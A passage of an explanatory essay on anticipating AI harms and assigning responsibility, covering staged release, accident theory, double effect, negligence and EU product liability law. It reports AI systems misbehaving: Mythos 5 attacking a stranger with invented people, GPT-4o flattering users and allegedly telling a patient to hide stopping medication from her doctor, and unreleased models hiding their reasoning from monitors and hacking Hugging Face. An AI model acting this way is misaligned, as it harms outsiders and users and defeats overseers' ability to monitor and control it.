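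Testing before release has found problems. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles, and three months later Mythos 5 took such steps against a stranger. But testers find only what they measure, and OpenAI missed its model's flattery because it had no test for it. Small trials also miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90 per cent chance of producing no cases. Among 100 million users, the same harm would affect about 10,000 people.

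In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few people first, so that harms have time to appear before many people are exposed. If a system starts with 10,000 users, the number doubles every month, and a harm takes six months to show, 640,000 people will be using the system when the harm appears. If the company keeps the number at 10,000 for those six months, it can learn about the harm with far fewer people exposed.

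OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use for propaganda. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, then published the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, two recent graduates built and released their own copy. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, in which case the trial's result was correct for that model but revealed little about its successors. A staged release also can't reveal effects that depend on nearly everyone using a system, such as employers losing trust in cover letters.

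Monitoring after release provides the most direct evidence of an AI system's consequences, because it measures those that have occurred. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked its warnings against the records of one university hospital. The software had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alarms for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic disputed the analysis but later revised the software. Such monitoring depends on an independent measure of the outcome, because a hospital that only counted alarms would not have found the missed cases.

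### What accidents teach

People who study industrial accidents have long doubted that organisations can list every danger in advance. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some surprises are inevitable in complex systems, because parts that each work correctly can interact in ways no designer foresaw.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before many famous disasters, people knew about the danger and did not act on it. In 1986 engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, because the cold could make the seals in its rockets fail. Managers launched it anyway, and all seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the seals had shown damage on earlier flights, and that each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance.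 AISI made a milder mistake of this kind when it kept giving models internet access because earlier models had caused no serious trouble.

Silicon Valley Bank is an even clearer case of successful anticipation. According to Kroll and colleagues, its risk staff ran a test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed. No brainstorming tool would have helped, because the bank had already identified the risk.

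Investigators who look for ignored warnings after a disaster will usually find some, since large organisations produce warnings all the time. To judge how informative a warning was, we would also have to count similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster. This problem is less serious for Challenger, where engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, than for cases that rest on a single memo.

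The practical advice is similar whether dangers are unforeseeable or merely ignored. Organisations should expect surprises, make small problems easy to report, investigate them without looking mainly for someone to blame, and give somebody the power to stop work. Kroll and colleagues warn that appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues treat the criticism as a ritual.

Aviation shows how reporting can help. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the American government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the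 agency that could punish them.

The AI industry has had similar near misses. In November 2022, a user complained on a Microsoft forum about rude replies from a test version of the company's chatbot, three months before the Bing chatbot's hostility made headlines. It isn't clear whether anyone responsible for the launch saw the complaint. AI developers may learn less from each report than airlines do, because airlines fly the same type of plane for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months and the new ones may fail in different ways. Some harms from AI could also be harder to notice than a plane crash, such as a gradual decline in what students learn.

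### When correction comes too late

Reporting and correction work only if people notice a harm while they can still undo it. In the Chinese study of students who used AI, the full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, and a student can't repeat those years. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, as Stability AI did, it can't recall the copies. Wiener made the same objection about machines that plan nuclear war.

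Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies that are easy to correct, so that mistakes matter less. He recommended keeping alternatives available, preferring small units to huge ones, and avoiding decisions that people can't make in small steps. An AI company could follow this advice by offering a model as an online service, which it can still withdraw, before letting anyone download the model. A school could keep setting some exams without AI, which would preserve an alternative and reveal any loss of learning.

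This advice has drawbacks. People who would benefit from a technology have to wait for it, and small systems are often more expensive to run. Collingridge also recognised that competition, which AI companies face, makes it harder to keep options open. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology or how to give those people a say.

The objection therefore limits the lesson from accidents but does not refute it. A company can reasonably watch for problems with a chatbot's tone after release and correct them. Waiting for an incident report would be reckless when the harm would be very large and permanent, even though the methods for anticipating such harms have little evidence behind them. Developers may then have to decide with no better evidence than a plausible mechanism and a test that shows part of it.

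### Can AI forecasters help?

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

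In these contests, someone else has already written the question and specified how to settle it, but thinking of the question is often the hardest part of anticipating consequences. An AI forecaster could have estimated the chance that GPT-4o's update would make the model flatter its users too much, but only if someone had thought to ask about flattery. Language models can now easily propose thousands of such questions, and forecasters could put a probability on each. That might help with the problem in the Farsight study, where specialists could not agree on which harms were likely.

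Forecasts of an AI system's consequences are harder to score than forecasts in a contest. A company sees only the results of the decision it makes, and if it acts on a warning, it may prevent the predicted harm and make the forecast look wrong. Forecasts of effects that take years to appear also take years to score, and a good record on questions that settle within months is weaker evidence of accuracy on these longer-term questions.

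AI forecasts are therefore most likely to help with narrow questions that will soon be answered, such as whether a company will have to withdraw an update within a month. A forecast that the GPT-4o update was likely to be withdrawn would have given OpenAI another reason to look into its testers' doubts before the launch.

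## Who is responsible when the harm was foreseeable?

If OpenAI had received such a forecast and launched the update anyway, it could not have claimed to be surprised by the flattery, but it could still truthfully have called it an unintended consequence. Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that designers often use the phrase this way, to acknowledge a harm while disowning it.

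### "There are always unintended consequences"

Their example is a coffee-shop conversation, combined from several they had over the years. A man enthusiastic about smart cities explains that a central computer could control the traffic and clear a path for ambulances. A feminist scholar replies that the system would also allow mass surveillance, and that a hacker or a breakdown could disrupt the whole city at once. She asks what use it is to reach the hospital sooner if the patient then waits for hours. "Sure," he says. "There are always unintended consequences." When she persists, he tells her that these are matters for policymakers, that hospitals have a separate budget, and that the city mustn't fall behind others.

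Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick". The name is a variation on the "god trick", the historian of science Donna Haraway's term for claiming to see everything from no particular position. An angel only carries out God's orders in one small area, and has no knowledge of the rest or no power over it. The man in the coffee shop likewise takes responsibility only for traffic. This apparent modesty lets him carry on with a project after hearing what harm it may do. Parvin and Pollock add that designers seem quick to take credit for side effects that turn out well.

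The scholar's two complaints differ in whether the traffic system causes the problem. Surveillance would be a consequence of the system by Merton's definition, so the people who build it should answer for it. The system doesn't cause the hospital queue, which already exists, but the queue is a reason to expect fewer saved lives, and perhaps to spend the money on something else. Parvin and Pollock think that Merton's definition makes it too easy to treat existing conditions as someone else's business. But a traffic engineer can't run a hospital, and cities have to divide up the work. People evade responsibility when they leave a problem to others while knowing that none of them has taken it on.

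Some effects are unforeseen. Betley and colleagues did not expect that training a model to write insecure code would lead it to generate statements that AI should enslave humans. After a harm occurs, people also exaggerate how foreseeable it was. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. A second group had the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed. In this group, 57 per cent called the city negligent. This is a good reason to distrust criticism that starts after a disaster, but it does not apply to the scholar in the coffee shop, who spoke beforehand.

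Parvin and Pollock concede that a phrase that doesn't imply blame can help critics expose and correct a problem when accusing someone would be too damaging. Similarly, American pilots who report a mistake to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty for it, but only if the mistake was inadvertent. The same limit seems sensible for designers. Leniency encourages people to report their mistakes, but if it also covered harms they knowingly accepted, it would mostly encourage them to accept more.

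### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have tried to say when a person may knowingly cause a harm as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if the aim is only to stay alive. In its traditional form it sets four conditions:

- The act is good in itself, or at least permissible.
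- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. The first bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill 100 people who live nearby. The second bombs a housing estate and kills 100 people to frighten the enemy into surrender. Both raids shorten the war by a month. According to the doctrine, the first may be permissible and the second is not, because only the second pilot uses the deaths as a means. The first raid would still have worked if everyone nearby had moved away the day before.

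We can apply the same conditions to an AI company. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At first, only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Suppose OpenAI expected that some customers would still use Astra to attack computers. The first three conditions are easy to meet, because selling a generally useful program is permissible, OpenAI does not want the attacks, and its business would do just as well without them.

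The fourth is much harder. Customers get most of the benefit and OpenAI gets the revenue, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. OpenAI also had to weigh these interests itself while preparing to sell its shares to the public, a situation in which Merton expected bias. In 1977 the political theorist Michael Walzer proposed a further requirement, that people who foresee a side effect must try to reduce it, even at some risk or loss to themselves. For example, a pilot might have to fly lower to aim better. By this standard, OpenAI's limits on Astra count in its favour, though they may not have gone far enough.

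A company that sells an AI companion might fail the third condition. If it keeps its subscribers by making lonely people dependent on the product, their dependence is its means of earning money. The company may regret this, but its plan would not work if nobody became dependent.

Critics of the doctrine doubt that anyone can reliably distinguish intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the second pilot only needs people to *seem* dead until the war is over, so he could deny that he intends their deaths. The companion company could likewise say that it intends only to gain subscriptions. This defense seems wrong, but philosophers have struggled to explain why. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon raised a deeper objection, that a person's intentions may affect how we judge the person without affecting whether the act is permissible. If two companies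 release identical models with identical safeguards, and only one cares about the victims, it would be strange to permit one release and forbid the other.

Neither side in this dispute thinks that calling a harm unintended is enough to excuse it. Even under the doctrine, the man in the coffee shop would have to explain why faster ambulances justify the surveillance.

### When nobody could predict the machine

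The doctrine assumes that somebody foresaw the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be no such person. He thought we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator usually meets this test. But a learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in use, so the manufacturer can't predict it, and the operator didn't write its rules and can't read them.

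Suppose a toy robot teaches itself to run and knocks over a child. The programmer is to blame if, as Samuel claimed, a machine's intentions are its programmer's. Otherwise, perhaps nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought society must either accept it or give up such machines. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them in war would be unethical.

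The usual objection is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the details. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they couldn't have known which child it would bite. A company that sells a robot able to learn to run can foresee that it will collide with things. AISI could not have predicted that Mythos 5 would invent people to put pressure on a stranger, but it decided to give the model open access to the internet.

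This objection is weaker when the *kind* of harm is new, as it was in Betley's experiment. If a careful developer had released such a model before anyone knew of the effect, perhaps nobody would have deserved blame. Perhaps nobody deserves blame either when a doctor's patient has an allergy that neither of them knew about, but few people think this reveals a gap in medical ethics. The doctor still has to treat the rash, explain what happened and record the allergy. Matthias's argument therefore shows that sometimes nobody may be to blame, but not that the developer has no duties afterwards.

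People often blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's software did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people who had made a distracted driver the last protection against software errors.

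### Negligence and defective products

Courts often don't need to settle these questions about blame. In a negligence case, the person harmed must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Negligence therefore covers the careless actor whom de Zwart's table leaves out.

A defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. In Edinburgh, Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. In 1963 the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even though an explosion was not. Two years earlier, judges had ruled for a company whose chartered ship spilled oil that caught fire in Sydney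 Harbour, because the company could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Few people could have foreseen the details of Mythos 5's attack, but many could have foreseen that a model with hacking skills and internet access might harm an outsider. A similar dispute is now before a federal court in Florida, where survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

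Under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and the previous law still covers older products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning, so foreseeability still plays some part.

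A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. The test also applies after launch if the company can still update its software, because it then remains in control of it. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a company might have used this defence for a model that became malicious after narrow training, but doing so would be much harder now.

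The directive also reduces the practical importance of Matthias's gap. Someone injured by an AI system doesn't need to find a blameworthy engineer or explain how the model works. If the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also help claimants who face excessive technical difficulty, if they show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A student who learned less because of a chatbot, or a jobseeker rejected by biased software, would have to rely on some other law.

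Member states must write these rules into their own law, and in some cases they may remove the defence for undiscoverable defects. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

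### A death after medical advice

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan that took Wan off an epilepsy drug in about 25 days and advised her to hide it from her doctor. Wan died in February, two days after her last dose. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when International Business Times UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

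The family's lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users could not override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice had less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have made a stricter rule, though not that it foresaw a death like this one. A complete ban on advice about prescriptions could also cause harm by preventing a chatbot from warning someone not to stop taking a drug suddenly.

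The parents also face the problem of causal imputation. They have to show that their daughter would have kept taking the drug if not for the chatbot, and that stopping it killed her. The medical examiner recorded the death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which sometimes also kills people who take their medicine.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. California generally doesn't let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. But in 1974 the state's highest court held that this protection does not apply to strict liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, have brought both kinds of claim against OpenAI, so Parvin and Pollock's concession about blame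 and correction is relevant to these cases.

Wan's case joins a group of similar cases, including Raine's, that one San Francisco court is handling together. They are still at an early stage. In August the judge approved the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### When people inside the company knew

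In lawsuits like these, lawyers look for records of what the company knew. In the 1970s a teenager, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned when another car hit the Ford Pinto he was riding in and the Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. At the trial, his lawyers showed that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness and that fixing it would have cost a few dollars a car. Ford would probably have had to compensate Grimshaw even without this evidence, but because of it the jury also awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

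*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described models that were hard or impossible to control in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

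If either company now released such a model without solving these problems, and the model deceived its users, the company could hardly call the deception unanticipated. It would have permitted the harm, in de Zwart's sense. A negligence case would turn to whether the company had taken reasonable care, rather than whether it could have foreseen the danger. In Europe, the company would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered a defect its own staff had described.

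But Mills relied on unnamed sources and cited no internal documents. A general fear that smarter models will trick people is also much less informative than Ford's crash tests, which showed what happened to a particular part. A court would want to know who warned whom about which model, how likely they thought the harm was, and what the managers did about it. Employees disagree about most important decisions, so dissent alone doesn't show that a decision was reckless.

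Statements on the record are better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that companies have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is even stronger evidence of what that company knew, because OpenAI named the model and the type of risk.

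The companies have responded to the warnings. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Unreleased models had already hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, so a developer can be responsible for harm to outsiders before it releases a model.

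Punishing companies for what they knew may lead them to write less down. A manager who has read about the Pinto might tell engineers to raise doubts by telephone, which would make it harder for the company to learn from those doubts. Laws that protect whistleblowers help a little, and California has had one for employees of the largest AI developers since January 2026. The European directive also reduces the problem, because the court will ask what anyone could have discovered, so a company gains no defence by avoiding tests of its model.
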